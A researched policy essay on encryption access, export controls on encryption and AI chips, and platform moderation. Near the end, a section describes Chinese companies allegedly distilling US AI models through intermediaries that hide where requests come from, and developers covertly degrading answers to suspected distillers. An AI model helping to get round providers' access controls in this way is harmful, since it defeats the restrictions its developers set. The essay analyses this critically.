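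In December an official at CISA advised Americans to use encrypted messaging, and the agency published guidance telling people at high risk, such as senior officials, to use only end-to-end encrypted communications. The FBI had spent decades trying to limit that kind of encryption. An FBI official who spoke to reporters at the same time recommended "responsibly managed" encryption, the bureau's term for encryption that a company can open for the police.

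Salt Typhoon is strong evidence against the keeper premise, but it has limits. Later government advisories traced the hackers' entry to known flaws in routers and other network equipment, so the wiretap law did not let them in. Ordinary phone calls are also not encrypted end to end, and an intruder deep inside a carrier's network might have listened to some of them without any wiretap system. But the law did ensure that the networks held something especially valuable. Salt Typhoon also shows how little an access system's legal purpose protects it, because a hostile state reached systems built for court-approved surveillance.

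A new escrow system would probably have better security than a collection of old telephone networks, but it would also hold more valuable secrets, and even the NSA has lost some of its own. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the agency. Criminals and states soon reused them, including in the WannaCry attack, which forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. Abuse by insiders is a smaller but real concern. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general told a senator of twelve cases over the previous decade in which employees had deliberately misused surveillance powers, sometimes to spy on partners.

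The government did not settle who should be responsible for preventing a repeat. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in January 2025 that the 1994 law obliged carriers to secure their networks against unlawful interception. It withdrew the ruling in November 2025, under a different majority.

### How often encryption stops an investigation

The FBI weakened its case for access to encrypted devices by overstating how many it could not open. Its director, Christopher Wray, repeatedly said that agents had been unable to open 7,775 phones and other devices in the 2017 financial year despite having legal authority to search them. In May 2018 the *Washington Post* reported that the bureau had counted many devices more than once because of errors in combining three databases. The true figure was probably between 1,000 and 2,000, and one internal estimate put it at about 1,200. Even 1,200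 locked devices could include evidence of terrible crimes, but officials had spent months asking Congress to act on a figure that was roughly six times too high.

In an earlier dispute, the FBI may not have looked hard for other ways into a phone before going to court. After a husband and wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, the bureau asked a court to make Apple write software that would help unlock one attacker's iPhone. It dropped the case in March 2016, when an outside company found a way into the phone. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2018 that FBI units had not consulted one another properly before the bureau went to court. One unit chief was also frustrated that the solution had ended the case against Apple. This is consistent with some officials wanting a legal precedent as much as access to the phone.

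The federal courts' annual wiretap reports show encryption spreading quickly. Investigators encountered it in 13 of 4,148 authorised wiretaps in 2015 and in 464 of 3,225, or about 14%, in 2019. In 438 of those 464 cases, they could not read the messages. The share may well be higher now that more people use encrypted apps. The reports also undercount the problem, because an agent who knows a suspect uses Signal has little reason to request a wiretap that will produce nothing.

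However, these figures count obstacles, and police who meet one may still solve the case with a witness, a location record or the phone of someone else in the conversation. *Low-Hanging Fruit* (Carter and Daskal, 2018) surveyed American police about digital evidence and found that their most common difficulty was working out which company held the data they needed. Training and a shared directory of companies would help with that without weakening anyone's encryption. The scale of the harm remains uncertain because nobody publishes a count of cases that failed only because of encryption.

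### Breaking into criminal phone networks

Police have also shown that they can read encrypted messages without exceptional access. EncroChat sold modified phones for around €1,500 per six-month subscription, and many of its roughly 60,000 users were criminals. In 2020 French and Dutch investigators hacked the network and read messages for several weeks before the company noticed. By June 2023 Europol, the EU's police agency, had counted 6,558 arrests and almost €900 million in seized or frozen assets.

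The FBI went further and ran a network itself. From 2018 it worked with an informant who was developing a secure phone called ANOM and selling it through criminal distributors. Each ANOM message carried a hidden extra key that let the police decrypt it. When the operation ended in June 2021, police had read some 27 million messages from about 12,000 devices and arrested more than 800 people. The hidden key worked much like the Clipper chip's back door, but the FBI put it only into phones that distributors sold to criminals.

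These operations weaken the claim that police must either have exceptional access or be unable to see criminals' communications. They also bear on Levy and Robinson's 2018 argument that criminals would not simply switch services if an access scheme became known. ANOM's customers did switch, and the network grew from about 3,000 active users to about 9,000 within months after police took down Sky ECC, a rival network, in March 2021. But these were unusually careful criminals who already paid for special phones, and less organised offenders might stay on WhatsApp out of habit.

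Agencies can fairly reply that such operations take years, cost a great deal and work best against networks that cater to criminals. They do little for a local detective investigating a man who exchanges abuse images on an ordinary app. Hacking individual phones might help there, but it gives police a reason to keep security flaws secret, and a flaw in one suspect's phone usually leaves other people's phones vulnerable too. France kept details of the EncroChat hack secret on national defence grounds, and defendants' lawyers in several countries argued that they could not properly test the evidence. Targeted hacking also requires trusting police to protect secrets, though a leak would expose much less than a leaked master key.

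### The British notice to Apple

Britain has since tried to secure access through a law that does not mention particular products. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 the home secretary can give a company a technical capability notice, an order to maintain the ability to help with investigations. Apple's optional Advanced Data Protection feature keeps the encryption keys for most iCloud data on users' own devices. In February 2025 Apple withdrew the feature from British users after receiving a notice first reported by the *Washington Post*.

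The government refused to confirm that the notice existed and asked the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about surveillance, to keep Apple's legal challenge secret. The tribunal rejected the request in April 2025. In a judgment on 19 November 2026 by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), it confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. According to Martin, the judges found that adversaries would learn nothing from confirmation that they could not find elsewhere. American officials had discussed the matter publicly for more than a year, and President Trump had compared it to something one hears about China.

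Carmichael and colleagues also describe how the dispute developed. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a way into Americans' data. In October the *Financial Times* reported that Britain had issued a new order in September. Apple's first claim lapsed because of a change in circumstances, and Apple brought a second in July 2026. The tribunal has not yet decided whether any notice was lawful and expects to hear the question in the first half of 2027.

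The secrecy makes it difficult to test the premise that whoever holds the power will look after it responsibly. Two members of the US Congress wrote to the tribunal that Britain had allowed Apple to brief the American vice-president and attorney general but had forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress. A legislature cannot judge whether someone will look after a power responsibly if it may not learn that the power exists. The British government answers that the safeguards are strict, that independent judges oversee the system, and that officials never have direct access to a company's systems. These safeguards do protect against abuse by the government, but they offer less protection against a thief who breaks into Apple, which was the risk that Advanced Data Protection reduced.

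Apple's British customers lost a security feature. Users elsewhere could still switch it on as of 21 November 2026, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). The effect on criminals is hard to see from outside. A British criminal can store files with an encrypted service that has received no notice, but police may still benefit from the change because many offenders never change their settings or their supplier.

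### Scanning messages in the European Union

In 2022 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a different way to reach the same material. Authorities would be able to order messaging and storage companies to search for child sexual abuse material. The original proposal covered encrypted messages. Because companies cannot read these, they would have to search them on the user's phone before encryption or after decryption, a method called client-side scanning.

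Searching for known images is fairly reliable, because software can compare each picture with digital fingerprints of images that investigators have already confirmed as illegal. Finding new images or adults grooming children is much harder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people send a billion pictures a day, that one in a million is illegal, and that a classifier catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It would find 900 illegal images and flag about a million innocent ones, so only about one flagged picture in 1,100 would be illegal. In a September 2025 open letter quoted in Breyer's *‘Danger to Democracy’*, more than 500 scientists similarly warned of unacceptable error rates at the scale of hundreds of millions of users. They also argued that scanning on the device undermines end-to-end encryption however engineers build it.

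The keeper premise applies here to whoever maintains the list. A phone that compares pictures with a secret list of fingerprints will search for whatever is on it, and the phone's owner cannot tell whether a government has added a political cartoon. Child-protection groups consider this risk remote compared with abuse that is happening now. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Joint Statement Calling for a Durable Legal Framework to Protect Children* (April 2026) described the loss of legal clarity for voluntary scanning as an immediate challenge for child protection. The foundation has also argued that matching known images works and protects privacy.

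Meister (2026) reported in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* that the European Commission still wanted to require companies to scan all their users, the European Parliament wanted to require scanning only of suspects, and the EU member states wanted scanning to be voluntary. The member states' own legal advisers considered general searches of private messages unlawful. Negotiators provisionally agreed to leave encrypted content out of the law, which would have ended the plan for client-side scanning.

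Meanwhile, an older, temporary law that permitted voluntary scanning expired in April 2026, after the Parliament refused in March to extend it. The Parliament voted on a replacement in July. *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025), a blog post with later updates, quotes a result of 314 votes to reject the replacement and 276 against rejecting it. Rejection required an absolute majority of 361, so the measure passed. It lasts until 3 April 2028 and does not apply to end-to-end encrypted messages.

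The agreement on encryption then began to look less secure. On 2 December 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reported that Ireland, which was chairing the member states' talks, had proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could let companies scan messages on users' devices after all. The day before, *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (The Brussels Times, 2026) had reported a new open letter with 594 signatories. By contrast, the Internet Watch Foundation told the Irish government that children's safety was at risk without a deal, according to *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* (O’Keeffe, 2026).

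Negotiators were due to meet on 8 December to finish the law, but Reuter thought it far from certain that they would. If they fail, companies can keep scanning unencrypted messages under the temporary law until April 2028.

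## Export controls and the attempt to deny technology to adversaries

While the FBI was asking for a way into encrypted calls at home, the US government was trying to stop strong encryption from leaving the country. That effort depended heavily on the premise that adversaries could be denied the technology. Refusing to sell something to an adversary achieves little if the adversary can copy it, buy it elsewhere or build it within a few months. Since 2022, the government has also tried to deny adversaries the chips that train and run AI systems, which has worked better than it did with encryption.

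### How export control works

American export controls begin with lists. The State Department administers the Munitions List, which covers weapons and other military goods. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Commerce Control List, which covers dual-use goods such as machine tools, sensors and computer chips. An exporter looks up the product, checks whether its entry requires a licence for the buyer's country, and applies for one if it does. Officials judge some applications case by case and others under a presumption of denial, which means they refuse unless the exporter gives an unusually good reason to approve.

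Other rules depend on the buyer. BIS publishes an Entity List of companies, laboratories and other organisations, and a seller may need a licence to supply them with goods that other buyers in the same country can get without one. End-use rules apply when an exporter knows that the buyer intends to use the goods for certain purposes, such as building missiles. The rules also apply outside the United States. A dealer in Dubai who resells an American chip to China may need a US licence, and so may a Taiwanese factory that makes certain chips with American tools.

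An export can take place inside the United States. If an engineer in California shows controlled technical data to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen, the law treats this as an export to China, known as a deemed export. The rule does not apply to sharing data with permanent residents, and it exempts published information and most basic university research. The June 2026 order that barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models applied a similar idea to a commercial product.

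Controls by one country do little if other countries sell the same thing. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls through a committee called COCOM, which the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced in 1996. Wassenaar members agree on common lists of items to control, which have included some hacking tools since 2013, but each government decides for itself whom to license. Changes to the lists need every member's consent, so Russia, which is a member, can block them.

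### When the bad actor is a state

In export controls, the bad actor is usually a government or an organisation that officials have named. A fraudster who loses access to a tool may give up or use a worse one, but a large state can spend billions of dollars over many years developing its own, so the controls usually only delay its access to the technology.

A state is also hard to separate from its citizens. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains why the chip controls of October 2022 covered the whole of China. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, the Chinese government works to make the best commercial AI available to the army. American officials had long been willing to restrict sales to the Chinese military, but they could not do so effectively if any company might pass the goods on. That is a good reason for a broad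 rule, but the rule also restricts a hospital or a games company in Shanghai because of what the army might do, which makes the cost premise harder to satisfy.

The harm is different too. Washington fears specific harms, such as better Chinese weapons, but it also fears that China might lead in AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would call much of that second risk structural, because each government has reason to fear the other's progress even if neither plans an attack. A state can also retaliate in ways a criminal can't. In October 2025, days after the United States extended its Entity List restrictions to the subsidiaries of listed companies, China announced broad controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The two governments then agreed to suspend both measures.

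### Encryption as a munition

Until late 1996 the United States classed most software that could encrypt messages as a munition. If a product used keys of 40 bits or less, the State Department routinely passed it to the Commerce Department, which let companies export it under a general licence (Froomkin, 1996). Officials generally refused anything stronger, apart from products for favoured uses such as banking. Nobody has clearly explained why they chose 40 bits, though one account quoted in Froomkin's *It Came From Planet Clipper* attributes it to political compromise.

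Key length matters because an attacker can always try every key. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. The official American standard at the time used 56 bits, which gives 65,536 times as many. In 1995 the French computer scientist Damien Doligez found a 40-bit key that protected a Netscape browser session by running idle computers for eight days. An intelligence agency could presumably do it much faster, and the export rules existed to preserve that ability.

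Software was hard to stop at a border. In 1993 the US Customs Service began a criminal investigation of Philip Zimmermann, the author of Pretty Good Privacy, on the suspicion that making the program available online amounted to exporting a munition without a licence. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published the program's source code, its human-readable instructions, as a book, because the rules did not restrict printed text. In 1994 the State Department had allowed a cryptography textbook to leave the country but refused permission for a disk containing the same code. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 pages of a later version of Pretty Good Privacy back into a computer and released it legally outside the United States.

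Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and officials told him he needed a licence to publish it. He sued in 1995 and won the 1996 ruling that source code was speech. The judge also held that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional restraint on that speech. A federal appeals court agreed in 1999 by two votes to one, then withdrew its decision so that a larger panel could hear the case. The government relaxed the export rules before the rehearing, so *Bernstein v. United States* never produced a lasting appellate ruling on them. Froomkin notes that a court in Washington, DC, dismissed a similar claim as a political question.

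The government relaxed its encryption controls in stages. It moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce list at the end of 1996 and permitted 56-bit exports more widely in 1998. In January 2000 it allowed companies to sell retail products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single technical review. As with key escrow, American companies' fear of losing foreign sales seems to have influenced the government more than the court cases did.

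The controls had some effect while they lasted. Froomkin reports that strong programs quickly spread abroad and that foreigners wrote their own, but he thinks the rules prevented a standard mass-market product from emerging. Many companies did not want to maintain separate domestic and foreign versions, so they sold the weak one to everybody. Windows 95 came with no encryption at all. Agencies therefore had several more years in which ordinary foreign traffic was easier to read. But someone planning a crime had a reason to seek out strong encryption and could download it free. The rules mostly weakened protection for people who never thought about encryption, including Americans.

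### The cost that appeared in 2015

Some of the harm from the encryption export rules outlasted the rules themselves. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two first agree on which encryption to use. In the 1990s engineers added deliberately weak "export-grade" options so that American software could legally serve foreign customers. The options were unnecessary after 2000, but many programs kept them to stay compatible with old machines.

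In March 2015, Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues in France announced that they had found a way to exploit this, which they called FREAK.

1. The attacker sits between a browser and a website, for example by controlling a wireless network, and asks the site for export-grade encryption.
2. The site replies with a weak 512-bit key. Because of a programming error, the browser accepts the key although it never asked for it.
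3. The attacker breaks the key and can then read or alter the traffic.

Breaking a weak key took hours, but many websites created one at startup and reused it until they restarted. An attacker could therefore break the key once and use it against every visitor with a flawed browser. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reports that researchers did this to the NSA's public website for about $100. The NSA had played a leading part in deciding which encryption Americans could export. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in *Attack of the week* (2015) that the websites of the White House and the tax authority were also vulnerable, as was the FBI's page for tips.

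Another team soon found a related attack called Logjam. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) traced it to the protocol itself. The server signed its weak key but not its choice of encryption, so an attacker could ask for the export-grade version and make the reply look normal to the browser. Most vulnerable sites also relied on the same two 512-bit prime numbers. Adrian and colleagues needed a week of preparatory calculations for each number, and could then break an individual connection in about 70 seconds.

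Both teams scanned the internet to measure how many servers still accepted the old options. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) published the figures for FREAK, and Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) published those for Logjam.

| Servers scanned in early 2015 | Exposed to FREAK | Exposed to Logjam |
|---|---|---|
| Secure sites among the million most popular domains | 9.6% | 8.4% |
| Secure web servers with certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 3.4% |
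| All secure web servers | 26.3% | not given |
| Mail servers that offer encryption | not given | 14.8% |

Administrators fixed many of the servers quickly. Durumeric and colleagues later found that the share of trusted web servers exposed to FREAK had fallen from 36.7% to 6.5%.

These are shares of servers that were open to attack, and neither team showed that criminals had attacked them. An attacker also had to be able to intercept the victim's connection. Programmers and administrators share the blame, since they could have removed the weak options at any time after 2000. But the options existed because of export rules, and anyone weighing the rules' drawbacks in 1995 would probably have counted lost sales and missed a security hole that would appear 20 years later.

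### AI chips from 2022 to 2025

Advanced AI chips are much easier to control than software because customs officers can seize them, and they can't be copied from a printed book as source code can. Their production also depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the best ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest features.

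The rules of October 2022 restricted sales to China of chipmaking equipment and of chips above certain thresholds for computing power and interconnect speed, which is how fast chips exchange data with each other. Nvidia responded by making versions of its chips with slower interconnects, which it could legally sell in China. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* criticises the thresholds because developers could train large models on many weaker chips, though inefficiently, and because manufacturers could understate the interconnect speed or let customers change it after the sale. In September 2023 the Chinese company Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made in China, well beyond the 14- or 16-nanometre level to which the controls were meant to limit Chinese factories.

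BIS tightened the rules in late 2023 by changing the thresholds and requiring a licence for sales to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to an office in another country. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) notes that BIS repeated this requirement in May 2026 because of confusion over which rules still applied.

Most of that confusion came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last week, in January 2025. The rule would have required licences to export advanced chips to almost anywhere in the world. It also introduced the first control on model weights, the trained parameters that make up an AI model. Anyone who copies the file of weights can run the model. The control covered the private weights of models trained with the most computing power and exempted published weights.

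Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the US AI diffusion rule as meant to keep advanced AI away from "malicious actors". Yet the rule also capped chip sales to friendly countries such as Switzerland and Poland, for reasons that phrase only partly describes. The government wanted to stop chips from leaking through third countries and to have some influence over where companies built the largest data centres.

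The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, days before most of it would have applied to companies. Technology companies and several allied governments had protested against it. BIS formally withdrew most of the rule in November 2026, including the control on weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That control was never tested in practice. It resembled the old encryption rules, since weights are as easy to copy as a program, but a closed model is easier to control than Pretty Good Privacy was because only a few companies hold a copy before it leaks.

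Policy then loosened for chips as well. On 8 December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, which was well above the previous limits, to approved customers in China. The same day, the Justice Department announced it had broken up a network accused of smuggling Nvidia chips, including H200s. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review starting 15 January 2026. Exporters had to certify that American buyers had enough supply and submit the chips to testing in the United States. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that the sales would help Chinese developers build better models and make the rules harder to enforce.

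### Renting the chips

A Chinese company that could not import a chip could still rent time on one. iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company on the Entity List, rented time on Nvidia's A100 chips, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. BIS had held for nearly twenty years that providing computing power over the internet was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access, but the bill still needed the Senate's approval. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) reported in early November that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, was looking for computing power from European companies, which was legal at the time.

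BIS closed much of the gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule regulates the chips, which avoids the old question of whether renting is exporting. Anyone who exports, resells or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

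The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 of them, a small fraction of what a leading developer uses to train a model. Operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading customers over several sites, because BIS adds together data centres that work as one. Those already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might divert them. It exempts qualifying American companies from this requirement.

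BIS (2026) said the rule would stop people from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions. That aim is reasonable, since banning shipments of a chip makes little sense if the buyer can use the same chip remotely. But each extension increases the number of people who must be policed. The 2022 rules mainly concerned manufacturers and their direct customers, while this one requires data centre operators in dozens of countries to find out who ultimately owns each large client.

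### Evidence that the chip controls bite

The most direct evidence is that Chinese companies are short of computing power. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions in July 2026, according to Shen (2026) in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*. In November DeepSeek, another leading developer, set daily limits for people who weren't paying and cut off their long conversations, which use more computing power, according to Lim (2026) in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*. Neither case shows how much of the shortage comes from the controls. Moonshot was also dealing with a surge in demand, and American companies have rationed their services when demand rose quickly.

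The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expected the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to computing power abroad, according to people familiar with the company. Another company, Z.AI, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, and a source said that the new rule could push the release into 2027 or later.

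These predictions come from unnamed people, and a company may have reasons to exaggerate. A forecast of long delays could persuade Washington to relent or Beijing to provide more chips, and it would also give the company an excuse for a late product. Z.AI has meanwhile partly worked around the problem by releasing a smaller model, GLM-5.4, and says that a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. Still, the companies' forecasts are consistent with their visible shortages, and it would be surprising if losing access to the best chips did not set them back.

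Smuggling weakens the controls by an unknown amount. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. CSIS also cites reports that China's main nuclear weapons laboratory had obtained restricted chips. That matters more than the total because a weapons laboratory may need only a few thousand chips and can pay a smuggler's price, while a company serving millions of people needs far more and finds them harder to hide. The controls therefore probably slow Chinese industry more than the Chinese military, although the military was the main reason for applying them to the whole country.

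### Distillation

Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, gives Chinese developers another way to save computing power. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 training examples, in two languages, to improve a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. One expensive answer from an American model can therefore be used many times, without any chip crossing a border. But distillation does not reproduce everything the stronger model can do, and it still takes computing power.

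In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) alleges that the companies took billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, over millions of requests. American developers do not sell their services in China, so the companies allegedly used cloud providers and grey-market intermediaries that hide where requests come from. The agencies judged that the Chinese government probably knew.

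The agencies conceded that distillation is "a legitimate and useful technique" in AI research, but considered these campaigns malicious because of their scale, their concealment and their breach of the model developers' terms. This distinction is defensible, but the agencies did not apply it carefully. They list gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI published it under a licence that lets anyone use and adapt it. They also list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although Anthropic did not release it until late September 2025. These errors don't refute the main accusation, but they suggest that the agencies paid less attention to which of the accused companies' actions were wrong once they had identified those companies as bad actors.

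China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry accused Washington of trying to keep a monopoly on computing power and threatened countermeasures. Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026) reported that the Foreign Ministry also rejected the advisory. The Commerce Ministry is right about the technique, as the agencies had already accepted, but it did not address the alleged use of intermediaries to evade the American companies' restrictions. Its comparison with American companies is also weak, because Chinese developers publish many of their models for others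 to build on.

Sources disagree about how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. The delay at Z.AI gives the official's view some support, because a source attributed part of the delay to better defences against distillation. If the official is right, the chip controls left open a major route for catching up, which OpenAI and Anthropic had to close themselves.

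The companies' defences can also harm legitimate customers. The agencies advised American developers to look for suspicious patterns of use and to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. A university group that sends thousands of similar questions for an experiment might look like a distiller and receive worse answers without knowing why.

### When denial works

Denial works best when a technology is physical, scarce and made by only a few suppliers. Enriched uranium meets those conditions, and advanced chips come close. Encryption software met none of them. Rented computing falls in between, since anyone can use it remotely but the chips are in a building that somebody owns. An AI model's answers are the hardest to control, because the supplier sells them to millions of people and cannot reliably tell which customers are competitors.

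Export controls also give China, which already had a strong interest in making its own chips, another reason to do so. Each tightening of the rules makes domestic suppliers more attractive to Chinese buyers who would have preferred Nvidia. Without the controls, however, China might have pursued independence at much the same speed, with more American chips to use in the meantime. Nobody can observe what China would have done in that case, so it is hard to tell whether the controls have sped up its chipmaking.

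The value of a delay depends on what people do with it. Export controls on encryption gave the NSA several years of easier interception, but afterward it still faced strong encryption. The controls would have been easier to justify if the government had spent those years helping American companies and agencies protect themselves, though the same rules discouraged them from doing so. *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, an essay in Just Security, accepts that AI controls can impose real costs and gain time, but argues that they cannot determine who leads, because leadership also depends on attracting engineers, investment and allies.

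A government that delays a hostile state's AI could use the time to fix software flaws that the state's models might find, to negotiate limits with that state, or to learn how to make the most capable systems safe. American policy in 2026 was not clearly organised around any of these goals. Within eleven months, officials made it easier for China to buy H200 chips and then much harder for Chinese companies to rent them. When BIS announced the remote-access rule, it explained which loophole it wanted to close but not what the United States would do with the extra time.

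## Platform moderation, bad accounts and product design

American officials had a specific adversary in mind when they restricted chips, but it is harder to say who causes the harm on social media. Since the 2016 American election, companies and lawmakers have mostly blamed fake accounts, foreign agents and criminal websites. These exist, but the bad-actor framing also assumes that people who intend harm cause most of it. Social media is a good place to test that assumption because researchers can often identify who posted a story and count how many people saw it.

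### Facebook's testimony in 2018

In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, answered questions from Congress for nearly ten hours over two days. Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, had used fake accounts to stir up American voters before the 2016 election.

In *Testimony of Mark Zuckerberg* (2018), Zuckerberg described Facebook as an idealistic company that had mostly focused on the good that connecting people can do. He said it had failed "to prevent these tools from being used for harm" (*Key points from Facebook-Zuckerberg hearings*, 2018). The word "tools" implies that other people did the harm, although Zuckerberg also called the failure his own mistake (PBS, *At Facebook, I'm responsible for what happens*).

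The bad-actor framing understates how much Facebook's product design contributed to the Cambridge Analytica leak. Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher, had written a personality quiz that about 300,000 people installed. Facebook let such apps collect information about users' friends, so the quiz gathered data on tens of millions of people who had not installed it. Kogan broke Facebook's rules by passing the data to Cambridge Analytica, but those rules had allowed him to collect it.

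Zuckerberg promised to limit the data that apps could collect, which changed the product for every developer, honest or not. His other promises were mainly aimed at finding culprits. He said Facebook would investigate every app that had gathered a lot of data before 2014, and would have more than 20,000 people working on security and content review by the end of the year. In July Nathaniel Gleicher, Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, announced that the company had removed 32 deceptive pages and accounts, and wrote that it was investing in staff and technology "to prevent bad actors misusing Facebook" (Gleicher, 2018).

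### Coordinated inauthentic behaviour

Facebook removed those accounts under a policy against what it called coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Gleicher and Rodriguez (2018), in *Removing Additional Inauthentic Activity from Facebook*, defined this as groups of accounts or pages that work together to deceive people about who they are and what they are doing. According to Facebook's *Inauthentic Behavior Report October 2020* (2020), the company acted on how accounts behaved, whatever they posted. Staff therefore did not have to decide whether a post was true.

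That has advantages. A company can apply the same rule to networks that support opposing parties, and a network of fake accounts contains few innocent people. Gleicher (2019) reported in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* that Facebook had taken down more than 50 networks in a year, some ahead of major elections.

But political manipulators ran only a small part of the inauthentic activity Facebook found. Gleicher and Rodriguez wrote that most of it was spam by people who wanted money. Spammers deceive on purpose, so they count as bad actors, but they post political outrage because it attracts clicks. If the feed promoted these posts less, spammers would have less reason to write them.

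The policy also covered little of what real people did. Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* notes that political campaigns routinely ask supporters to post together, and that real users unwittingly share material written by foreign operatives. After the 2020 election, supporters of Donald Trump organised on Facebook under the slogan "Stop the Steal", falsely claiming that Democrats had stolen the vote. Many used their own names, and SiliconANGLE (2021) reports that Facebook then realised it had "little policy around coordinated authentic harm".

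In September 2021 Facebook began to act against networks of real accounts that broke its rules together, starting with fewer than 150 accounts, pages and groups linked to Querdenken, a German movement against Covid restrictions. The company no longer treated a false identity as the mark of a bad actor, and it had to judge what the group was doing. The media researcher Richard Rogers has questioned Facebook's original policy, which targeted "coordinated inauthentic behaviour". In a talk summarised in snurb.info's *Towards a New Typology for 'Coordinated Inauthentic Behaviour'* (2024), he argued that Facebook had narrowed the definition over time, and asked whether this let it keep dubious coordinated posts on the site.

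Nobody knows exactly how much effect the foreign accounts had, but one careful study found little. Eady and colleagues (2023) linked a survey of nearly 1,500 Americans to what appeared in their Twitter feeds in 2016. About 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian accounts, and most of that group were strong Republicans. Posts from news organisations and American politicians far outnumbered the Russian ones. Eady and colleagues found no relationship between seeing Russian posts and changes in attitudes or voting. The study covered only Twitter, and it could have missed a small effect, which might matter in a close election.

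### Section 230 and FOSTA

Lawmakers looked for bad actors among the websites themselves. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops American courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post, so a person harmed by a post can usually sue its author but not the service. It also protects services that remove material in good faith, but it has never blocked federal criminal prosecutions.

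In 2020 the Justice Department proposed denying Section 230 protection to "truly bad actors", meaning services that purposely facilitate crime. Congress had already limited that protection in sex trafficking cases with the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA), which became law on 11 April 2018. The act made it a federal crime to run a website with intent to promote or facilitate someone else's prostitution, with heavier penalties for operators who recklessly disregarded sex trafficking. It also let states prosecute websites, and victims sue them, in some trafficking cases that Section 230 had blocked.

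FOSTA's main target was Backpage, a classified advertising site that had used Section 230 to defeat victims' lawsuits. In 2017 a Senate investigation found that Backpage had deleted words suggesting that children were for sale and then published the advertisements. Few websites have deserved the bad-actor label more, but federal agents seized Backpage on 6 April 2018, five days before FOSTA became law, and prosecutors charged the people behind it under older statutes.

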